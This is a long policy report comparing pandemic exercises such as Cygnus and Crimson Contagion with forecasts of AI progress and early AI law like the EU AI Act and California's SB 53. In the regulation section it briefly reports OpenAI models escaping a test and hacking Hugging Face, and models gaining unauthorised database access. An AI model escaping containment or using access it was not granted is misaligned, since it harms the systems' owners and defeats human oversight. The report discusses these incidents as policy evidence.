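The replies in the last group are the least convincing. The agency did not identify a paper on South Korea, and said instead that screening travellers at ports had been of minimal use in several outbreaks and that details of the individual cases had not been released. On quarantine, it replied that background research had gone into its guidance and that any decision to compel people lay outside Public Health England's remit. It also pointed out that staff had successfully managed an imported case of MERS in August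 2018 using procedures developed after the exercise, which is evidence of learning, though from a single patient.

Christopher Wormald, the health department's most senior official, told the inquiry that the department had partly pursued some of the actions and had not completed all of them. The unfinished actions included the South Korean paper and the planning for quarantine. According to Hallett, nobody had allocated the 12 actions, which may be why a third of them were outside the remit of the only agency that later answered for them. The department had also put a study of East Asian quarantine methods on hold in 2016, when it reordered its priorities.

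Exercise Alice was also small. The agency wrote that laboratories had rehearsed scaling up their testing across a range of outbreaks. But Duncan Selbie, who had run Public Health England, told the inquiry that for diseases like MERS "large scale" meant a few hundred cases, and that the organisation had never planned to do mass testing or mass contact tracing. Planners had picked the right family of virus but imagined an outbreak that existing hospitals and laboratories could nearly handle. Few people outside the health service could learn from the exercise. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not hear of it until autumn 2022.

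### Exercise Cygnus and its 22 lessons

Eight months after Alice, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. They played officials in the pandemic's seventh week, with up to half the population affected and 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The exercise report concluded that the UK's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic.

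Exercise Cygnus produced 22 detailed lessons, including that the NHS, social care and mortuary services could not expand fast enough. Participants relied on their memories of the 2009 pandemic instead of opening the plans. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would have needed a great deal of support to take them.

These findings support Hancock's view that the country would have been in trouble whichever virus came. The Cygnus scenario also began in week seven, so the exercise did not test early efforts to stop the virus.

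Ministers, including the Prime Minister, Theresa May, met in February 2017 to discuss pandemic influenza. They agreed that the government should consider whether people outside essential services should stay at home, describe several possible kinds of pandemic in detail, and look at more radical ways of slowing transmission. This was much of the thinking that the government lacked three years later. But the new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board left all three out of the work plan it drew up that April.

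The board drafted emergency legislation and did some work on managing excess deaths. It then held no meetings between November 2018 and November 2019, and next met on 23 January 2020. Hancock told the inquiry that the board's existence had been reassuring. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete across the UK.

The main reason officials gave was Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff from several pandemic projects. But the readiness board had already missed its original deadline of early 2018. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, argued that Yellowhammer had left the country "match fit" for Covid-19, because the government recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy. Officials also learned more about supply chains and built up stocks of critical medicines, which helped during the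 pandemic. Such disruption was not unusual. One official told the inquiry that civil emergencies had displaced other Cabinet Office work at least 32 times since 2009.

### Crimson Contagion

The US exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from 13 to 16 August 2019 and involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 74 local health bodies, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, and 87 hospitals. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes the scenario, in which tourists in China catch a new strain of bird influenza and carry it home by air, and the first American case appears in Chicago. Forecasters in the scenario expect 110 million Americans to fall ill, 7.7 million to need hospital care and 586,000 to die. That is about one death for every 190 people who fall ill, which makes the disease much milder than the British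 planners' influenza.

HHS was supposed to lead the response, but the exercise showed that it had little power to do so. It could not assign work to other departments and had no money to pay them for it. The main disaster relief law, the Stafford Act, did not mention pandemics in its definition of a major disaster, so the federal disaster fund was probably unavailable. Participants did not know how far they could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defence, to make companies produce equipment.

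HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion in new funding as soon as anyone identified the virus. American factories could not make enough masks, needles, syringes or drugs, and factories abroad could not make up the shortfall in a worldwide outbreak. States were confused about how to ask for federal supplies.

None of these problems depended on the virus being influenza, but other parts of the exercise did. The imaginary virus responded to existing antiviral drugs, and the government could use a poorly matched stockpiled vaccine as a first dose. Insurance Journal reported that neither the federal nor Colorado's account of the exercise suggested much attention to testing. Tests are plentiful for influenza but did not exist for a new coronavirus. The exercise also started 47 days after the first American case, in the seventh week, as Cygnus had. Both governments therefore practiced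 being overwhelmed but skipped the early weeks, when testing and tracing matter most.

*Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance*, a research agenda on global catastrophic risks, suggests that influenza exercises may have shaped what decision-makers in many countries expected, so that the coronavirus caught them off guard. That would fit the American transport workshops, where working with one scenario led experts to favour investments that suited it. It remains a hypothesis, because there is no way to observe how the same officials would have responded in 2020 without the exercises.

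British officials had more than three years between Cygnus and Covid-19. The Americans had under five months between their exercise and the first reports from Wuhan, and the HHS report on the exercise was not dated until January 2020. No government could have built mask factories in under five months, but it might have settled who was in charge and who would pay, since those questions only needed decisions.

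### What the states did with it

Colorado's health officials wrote after the exercise that nobody was sure where to look for statewide supplies, and that staff needed a better understanding of the national stockpile. In spring 2020 the stockpile sent the state about 99,000 high-grade masks, 230,000 surgical masks and other equipment. The shipment was expected to last the state's hospitals about two days. Scott Bookman, who ran the state's response, said that no plan had allowed for every state being hit at once with no federal support. The exercise had imagined a nationwide outbreak, but Colorado still expected outside help.

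There is better evidence that New Mexico used the exercise's lessons. In *How New Mexico Prepared for COVID-19* (2021), a podcast by the research organisation CNA, two officials from the state's response discussed how the exercise had shaped it. The state also planned early. The New Mexico Department of Health's *Coronavirus Pandemic Plan* (2020) is dated 7 February, 33 days before the state's first case.

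Planners in New Mexico adapted their influenza systems to the new coronavirus. Clinics around the state were sending a few samples a week from patients with influenza-like illness, and the state laboratory could test the same samples for the new virus. A system that tracked hospitalized influenza patients in seven counties could also track coronavirus patients. The planners dropped assumptions that no longer held. They wrote that people without symptoms might spread the infection, and that distancing and infection control would matter more without vaccines and antiviral drugs. The slogan "Ready for flu, ready for anything" was partly true for officials who checked which of their influenza preparations still applied.

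By September 2020 neighbouring Arizona had more than twice as many cases and nearly twice as many deaths per 100,000 people as New Mexico. But Arizona had also taken part in Crimson Contagion, so the exercise cannot explain the difference by itself. Scientific American's *How New Mexico Controlled the Spread of COVID-19* (2020) gives other reasons: a single state health agency, a governor who had once run it, laboratories working around the clock, and researchers who modelled what would happen if the state reopened schools or relaxed travel rules. In early May, as Arizona was reopening, its administration told its own modelling team to stop work, then reversed the decision after a public outcry.

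New Mexico's results were uneven. Native Americans are 11 per cent of its population but accounted for more than half of its early cases. The comparison also covers only the first six months.

### Laws and duties in force beforehand

New Mexico could move quickly partly because the law already let the governor cancel public gatherings and close schools. The governor declared an emergency on the day of the first case, closed schools two days after that, and later imposed a 14-day quarantine on most people arriving in the state. These rules were binding, and the state notified one mayor of a $5,000 fine for defying its orders after he held a Fourth of July parade.

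The governor had to choose the measures at the time but did not need new legislation. Such a law avoids much of the forecasting problem, because legislators do not have to guess which disease will come. In Colorado, a committee had made more specific preparations by drafting executive orders for a governor to sign in a pandemic, all of which concerned influenza.

British law was less ready. Hancock told the inquiry that the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 caused confusion at the borders, because the UK government controls them but the devolved governments were partly responsible for health measures there. In 2017 Public Health England reviewed health services at ports and found no document explaining how the agencies should work together. In November 2019 the health department agreed to a programme that included emergency plans for all significant ports and quarantine facilities,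 but it was unfinished when Covid-19 arrived.

South Korea and Taiwan are the usual examples of countries that learned from an earlier outbreak. After MERS, South Korea added spare hospital beds for isolation and built a network of public and private laboratories that could increase testing rapidly. In January 2020 it detected its first cases of Covid-19 and quickly isolated people who might pass on the infection. After SARS, Taiwan could take just a few days to trace people who might have been exposed, and it required them to quarantine. It also restricted international travel early.

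Wormald thought the main difference was that South Korea could contain a much larger outbreak than the UK. In the grid above, South Korea had moved the boundary between the two columns to the right. Doing so required an expensive scare from a related virus and continued spending on beds and laboratories afterwards, but not a correct forecast of Covid-19.

Hallett's account of both countries calls for some caution because it draws on evidence from Jeremy Hunt, Britain's health secretary from 2012 to 2018. Hallett says only that the two countries' experience may offer lessons. The UK had one SARS infection and no comparable outbreak of MERS, so its politicians would have had to spend the money without a serious outbreak to prompt them.

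International duties applied to outbreaks in general, but countries put much of their effort into influenza. The International Health Regulations require countries to maintain core capacities for detecting, reporting and responding to outbreaks. In 2011 WHO set up a separate framework for influenza pandemics, but there was no equivalent for other kinds. According to a 2019 assessment co-written by Nuzzo, only 5 per cent of countries had a plan for sharing genetic data or clinical samples of viruses other than influenza.

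Vietnam used the Regulations to prepare for diseases other than influenza. *Testing early warning and response systems through a full-scale exercise in Vietnam* describes a three-day exercise in August 2018 in which health workers, from villages to the national ministry, responded to actors playing patients with severe pneumonia. Laboratories then confirmed the illness as MERS. The exercise started with a single patient, so it tested early detection, which the British and American influenza exercises had skipped. Health workers detected and reported the warning signs appropriately and recognised the case as a high-risk event.

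### Scores for preparedness

The assessment Nuzzo worked on, the Global Health Security Index, graded countries on their readiness for epidemics. In 2019, people in the UK and abroad widely believed that the UK was among the best-prepared countries in the world, partly because of its place in the Index. Hallett's response is that the UK was prepared to carry out the 2011 strategy, which ministers abandoned at the first opportunity.

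A simple comparison of countries' preparedness scores with their reported Covid-19 deaths is not enough to show that the scores are worthless. Countries had reported more than 7 million deaths to WHO by March 2024, but the true number is probably far higher. Good laboratories raise a country's score and also help it find and report more of its deaths, so the comparison could make preparation look harmful. Countries with older or less healthy populations would have lost more people under any plan. A fair comparison would use an estimate of all extra deaths, adjusted for age and health.

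A government can also score high and then fail to use the capacity it has. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* traces such a failure in the United States. Officials recorded lessons from the 2009 pandemic, including some about protective equipment, and the White House set up an office to lead pandemic preparation after Ebola reached the country in 2014. The paper describes what followed as an erosion of that vigilance.

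### Failures of foresight and failures to act

Officials had received a warning about most of what the UK lacked in early 2020:

| Missing in early 2020 | Earlier warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and tracing for thousands of cases | Exercises on SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2016 | Kept a system meant for a few hundred |
| Quarantine for large numbers | The same exercises; a health department board meeting in 2016 | Put the work on hold |
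| Extra capacity in social care | Exercise Cygnus, 2016 | Had not finished by June 2020 |
| Emergency plans at all major ports | Public Health England's review, 2017 | Agreed a programme two years later and did not complete it |
| A scenario for a coronavirus pandemic | WHO's research lists, 2017 and 2018 | Kept the scenario based on SARS |
| An estimate of what a long lockdown would cost | None specific to it | Nothing |

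Planners lacked a scenario for a coronavirus on that scale and an estimate of lockdown's costs, mainly because they did not imagine such an outbreak or a government that would close the country to stop it. The other failures were failures to act. Better forecasts would not have helped with social care, because officials had already had a correct finding about it for more than three years.

The two kinds of failure are connected, though, because the faulty scenario made inaction look reasonable. Every large outbreak in the risk assessments was influenza, and officials believed nobody could contain influenza, so no department had a reason to pay for tracing thousands of people. For testing, it is hard to tell how far officials ignored a warning and how far they followed their plan.

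Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Members of an inquiry know which of the old recommendations mattered, while an official in 2017 had dozens to consider, along with floods, terrorist attacks and a possible no-deal Brexit. A fairer test is whether officials prioritised all the recommendations from those years sensibly at the time, including the ones that turned out not to matter. By that test, leaving out quarantine might be understandable, but leaving out social care would not be, since it would have been needed in any pandemic and came up repeatedly.

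The UK government has since changed some of this. Its 2022 risk assessment has more general pandemic scenarios, and a board covering many kinds of pandemic has replaced the one for influenza. However, the wider resilience plan published that year came with no new funding and has deadlines as late as 2030.

Hallett's recommendations amount to planned revision. She wants the four governments of the UK to reassess their emergency strategy and hold a joint pandemic exercise at least every three years. They would publish the findings of each exercise within three months and a plan assigning responsibilities within six. Under that timetable, care homes and councils would have had the findings of Cygnus by January 2017 and a list of responsibilities by April. The Local Government Association did not obtain the report until 2020, after another body went to court.

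The recommendations would still rely on ministers to keep to the dates. Nobody could sue to enforce a timetable adopted only as policy, whereas people did sue over the American air quality reviews. A government could therefore miss the next exercise for the same reason its predecessors stopped work on Cygnus.

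## How far forecasts of AI capabilities missed, 2016 to 2026

AI forecasts have been tested much more often than the assumptions of pandemic planners, who had only a few outbreaks to check them against. Since 2016, forecasters have given dates and probabilities for particular AI achievements, and many of those dates have passed. When the forecasts were wrong, AI usually reached the milestone sooner than expected. The main exceptions are predictions by company leaders and predictions of some effects outside the laboratory.

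### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) calls this milestone "high-level machine intelligence". Later surveys repeated the question or asked a very similar one.

| Survey | Year by which respondents gave a 50 per cent chance |
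|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| Late 2019 (a separate survey) | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |

The forecast date hardly changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The 2023 figures come from a survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In the 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a small group who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, though a change of that size could easily be chance.

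Nobody can score the 2047 forecast yet, and it depends heavily on how the question was asked. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents a set of years and asked how likely the milestone was by each, and gave the other half a set of probabilities and asked for the years. The first group's answers put a 50 per cent chance 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116.

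Narrower milestones are easier to check. In 2023 the researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, the median date was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd writes that OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

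The researchers also seem to have got the order wrong. In 2023 they expected machines to be able to wire a new house ten years before being able to solve a problem of this sort.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and others were superforecasters, people chosen mainly for their accuracy in earlier forecasting contests. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Four of them concerned AI tests, and on each the participants had thought the actual result unlikely:

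| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition maths problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

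The same general improvement in language models underlies all four results, so they are closer to one large miss than to four independent ones. The superforecasters, who had the better record on other subjects, missed by more.

The same participants were too optimistic about green energy, so they were not simply cautious about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the specialists' median was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

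Individual forecasters did no better overall than two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other continuing the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate, but still did not beat the trend formula. The formulas had an advantage because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. Even so, an official who can't afford a panel of experts gives up less accuracy than one might expect by extending the trend in past data.

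The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions like these and their views on long-term risk, so the questions give officials little help in deciding whose long-term warnings to trust. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either side's views.

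### One-year forecasts for 2025

People who already expected fast progress did better over a shorter period. The AI Digest, a website about AI, asked 421 people, mostly followers of its newsletter and posts on X, to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, helped score the answers.

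| Question | When people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench, where a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard maths (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
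| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters' predictions were close on research tasks and maths, and slightly too high on software. They were much too low on cybersecurity, partly because some forecasters expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny.

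Revenue was the biggest miss. The survey had supplied an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have taken it from about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

The forecasters also gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Many respondents had doubted that models could help experts invent new kinds of weapon, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. The danger came from models giving useful help to people with only basic training. Another question, on the risk from persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks in April 2025.

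### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts made over the previous 18 months, including Todd's own. Many came from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's first rounds. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. These forecasts were more bullish than most of the panel's. AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. On a programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd predicted 23 per cent by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025.

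Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had passed $100 billion in July.

Todd gives two reasons for these misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one. Todd had also misread how test scores rise. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a formula that makes this second mistake easy to see:

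score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and *a* determines how sharply scores climb as capability rises. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 179 models and 38 tests and found that the capability of the best models rose at a steady rate.

If a(C − D) rises by 2.2 every year, the scores in four successive years can be about 1, 10, 50 and 90 per cent. A forecaster who sees the score go from 1 to 10 and adds another nine points will predict 19 and be wrong by 31, even though the underlying progress didn't speed up. Forecasting is still hard with the formula, because nobody can measure a new test's difficulty well while every model scores near zero. Ho and colleagues think their figures for the newest tests are probably too high for this reason.

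### Predictions that came true late or not at all

Company leaders erred the other way, though Todd thinks only by a little. Anyone who read "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have done pretty well. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher. Of the five well-known predictions its editors had settled by September 2026, they marked four as missed:

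- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on AI making radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic, on AI writing 90 per cent of code by 2025
- Elon Musk, on AI being smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman of OpenAI, on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025

The only hit among the five predictions was the Olympiad gold medal, which superforecasters had thought very unlikely. Five predictions are a small sample, and the editors picked them for being attention-grabbing, which favours extreme ones. The annual State of AI Report has a longer record. Its team graded 69 of its own year-ahead forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

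AI has affected the wider economy more slowly than the boldest forecasters predicted, but no more slowly than most expected. Todd and most of the panel predicted no large effect on growth or employment by now, and there has been none. Most expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, slightly below the actual figure of 5.7 per cent. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

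### Time horizons in November 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. It determines task length by timing skilled people on a large set of tasks, most of them in software. METR estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

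A doubling every 3.6 months is about a tenfold increase every year. An early 2026 post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, had already noted this pace, up from roughly threefold a year before 2024, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The November figure shows no slowdown so far. Most forecasters on Todd's panel had expected the horizon at a stricter 80 per cent success rate to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that length in April.

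The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in the figures for how long tasks take people, including tasks that no person had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between testers, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

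Models also do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from test scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious objection to treating a model with a 27-hour horizon as equivalent to an employee who can do 27-hour tasks, but a weaker objection to expecting rapid change. At METR's pace, horizons would grow 33-fold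 in about 18 months. However, Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing more slowly than the extrapolations, which would make the lag longer.

### Errors about what drives progress

A large language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of writing. For years the most visible way to improve a model was to make this stage bigger, with more data and computation. Some of the best-known forecasting methods, which Sarma and colleagues call compute-centric, project AI's abilities from trends in processing power, hardware investment and the computation used in training.

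Other sources of improvement have mattered a great deal. After the first stage of training, developers can use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This works best in maths and coding, where a computer can check the answers, and AI exceeded forecasts most in those subjects. Developers can also let a model reason for longer before it answers, or give it software tools and let it work as an agent. The computation a model uses while answering does not count towards its training total.

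Better methods also reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability, by about sixfold a year, Ho and colleagues estimate. At that rate, a model that takes 36 units of computation to train today could be matched with six units next year and one the year after. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities.

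Researchers had not expected algorithms to matter so much. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked them how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade if any one of five inputs had been halved. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI the most, and halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms the least. The differences were modest, and so many people answered 0 or 100 per cent that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question. The question was also about the past, so the answers are only indirect evidence of what researchers expected next.

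Forecasters can identify what drives AI progress and still get the dates wrong. In March 2025, Todd correctly named four drivers, including reinforcement learning and agents, but forecast too little progress.

AI itself may now be another driver. METR estimated in November 2026 that progress on Anthropic's own index of test scores had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the speed-up by helping with research, but it had no decisive evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's broader estimate of the speed-up as about twofold, with a range from 1.3 to 3. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help.

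### Errors that matter to rules and to scenarios

Errors about what drives AI progress cause the most trouble for people who write binding rules, because a rule often measures the expected cause of a danger. The American export limits applied to single computers and did not cover clusters. A legal duty that begins above a set amount of training computation has the same weakness, since a model can become more capable without passing that threshold.

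Timing errors matter to rule-writers because legislation is slow. At METR's pace, time horizons grow about 32-fold in 18 months, the time a full Office of Technology Assessment study could take, and about a hundredfold in two years. A legislature can reduce this problem by tying duties to what a model can do instead of to a date, as long as somebody tests the models often enough to notice new capabilities.

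Scenario-writers can handle a wrong date fairly easily by writing a fast and a slow version of the same story. The danger is that they leave out the fast one. Some guides advise making scenarios about equally likely, and a planner following that advice in 2022 would have dropped the Olympiad gold medal, which had a forecast probability of 2.3 per cent. The forecasting record suggests keeping a scenario in which AI advances much faster than the median expert expects, even when experts consider it remote.

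Errors about the kind of capability are the worst ones for scenario-writers, because none of their scenarios includes the event. A team that relied on the 2023 survey would probably have written about robots in the building trades before AI doing original mathematics. A team that worried only about experts inventing new weapons would have had nothing on how novices might use a chatbot. Rule-writers make the same mistake when they regulate the wrong use, but they can also impose a general duty, such as testing for dangerous abilities before release, that doesn't require them to name the danger in advance.

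## Early binding rules for AI, 2021 to 2026

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. No government had passed a comprehensive law on AI before, so the drafters had to guess which uses would cause harm. Legislators have since added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which the draft left out, banned a practice it did not list, and postponed the largest group of duties. American rules were narrower, but several, like the European law, relied on the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model.

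### The case for binding early

One argument for early rules is that making a law takes years. The AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, 52 months after the Commission's proposal. If the Commission had waited for ChatGPT and worked at the same pace, those duties would have applied in March 2027. Because a draft was already before Parliament when ChatGPT came out, legislators could add a chapter instead of starting again. An early law can be worth having even if it covers the wrong things, because officials can amend it.

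The comparison probably overstates the time saved, because a short law on general-purpose models alone might have passed much faster than one that also covers exam scoring and surgical robots.

Supporters also argue that companies get harder to regulate as they grow and customers come to depend on them, which is Collingridge's power premise applied to AI firms. California offers some evidence. In 2024 eight of the state's members of Congress intervened over SB 1047, a state AI safety bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In September 2025 California enacted a narrower law, SB 53. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators had weakened its safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them. The leading AI companies' combined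 revenue has more than tripled since the end of 2025, so a legislature starting now would face richer opponents.

But companies can also change their minds. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, yet in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law after its own models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). An incident can create new support for rules, and a legislator who prefers to wait can reasonably count on that.

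Legislators write worse laws in a crisis, when they have plenty of support and little time. British ministers devised a national lockdown as they went along. After American computers turned up at Russian and Chinese military sites, Congress wrote into law a speed limit that ordinary processors exceeded within two years. A legislature that already had a considered draft could use the support a crisis brings without improvising the contents.

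If lawmakers wait for proof of harm, it may be too late to undo it. A company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, for example. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, notes that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases. It describes SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma, because the law requires companies to produce evidence about risks that can inform later rules. Such a law depends less on forecasts than a ban does, but its drafters must still guess which companies and events to cover.

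### From a list of uses to general-purpose models

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned a few practices and placed heavy duties on high-risk uses and lighter ones on limited-risk uses. The high-risk list has stayed similar in character since. Examples in the Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, along with safety components in transport and medical devices.

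Sorting by use works well when a product has one purpose. A small firm that sells a program for ranking job applicants knows that employers will use it for hiring, so a law can reasonably require the firm to manage the risks of hiring. Suppose, though, that the firm built its program on another company's language model. That company knows what data went into the model and where it tends to go wrong, but it didn't make the model for hiring, and other customers use it to write poems or fix computer code. Under a law organised only by use, the small firm would carry all the duties, and the model's developer might carry none despite having most of the information.

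OpenAI had released GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, in 2020. The drafters' mistake was therefore about the kind of danger. They misjudged how much a technology already on sale would matter, rather than failing to foresee a later invention.

The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament added a chapter to the EU's proposed AI Act on general-purpose models, such as those from OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral. Developers must document how they built these models and give information to firms that build on them. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties apply however customers use the model. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

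The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP (single arithmetic steps) to train it. The developer can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold using criteria such as the number of users.

The legislators apparently expected the number to go out of date, because they let the Commission change it without a new law. The Act gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change. The Commission makes the change by adopting a delegated act, a measure that an existing law empowers it to make. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by three months. The Commission's power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes it. The Commission can extend the list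 of high-risk uses in the same way.

Changing the number in this way would take several months plus drafting time, much less than the almost ten years between the EU court's ruling on gene-edited plants and the start of the new rules. The Commission would also avoid a full negotiation among governments each time, though it would still have to decide that the old number is wrong.

### The Digital Omnibus and the missing standards

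On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the AI Act. Sources disagree about when the amendment was adopted. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. But footnotes to the official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), put Parliament's vote on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. Parliament's resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), also gives 16 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

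The main duties on high-risk systems had been due to begin on 2 August 2026, so legislators postponed them with six days to spare.

| High-risk AI system | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed use, such as hiring, exam scoring or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

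The official reason for the delay is a lack of harmonised standards, which has little to do with AI itself. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and secure, for example, but doesn't specify how accurate a program for ranking job applicants has to be. Harmonised standards, which are technical documents from European standards bodies, are supposed to fill in these details, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Without them, each company has to work out for itself what the Act requires and hope that a regulator agrees.

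The Commission asked two standards bodies for these documents in May 2023, over a year before the Act was final, and gave them until April 2025. They missed that deadline, and then missed the August deadline the Commission set in June 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. National governments were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the Act.

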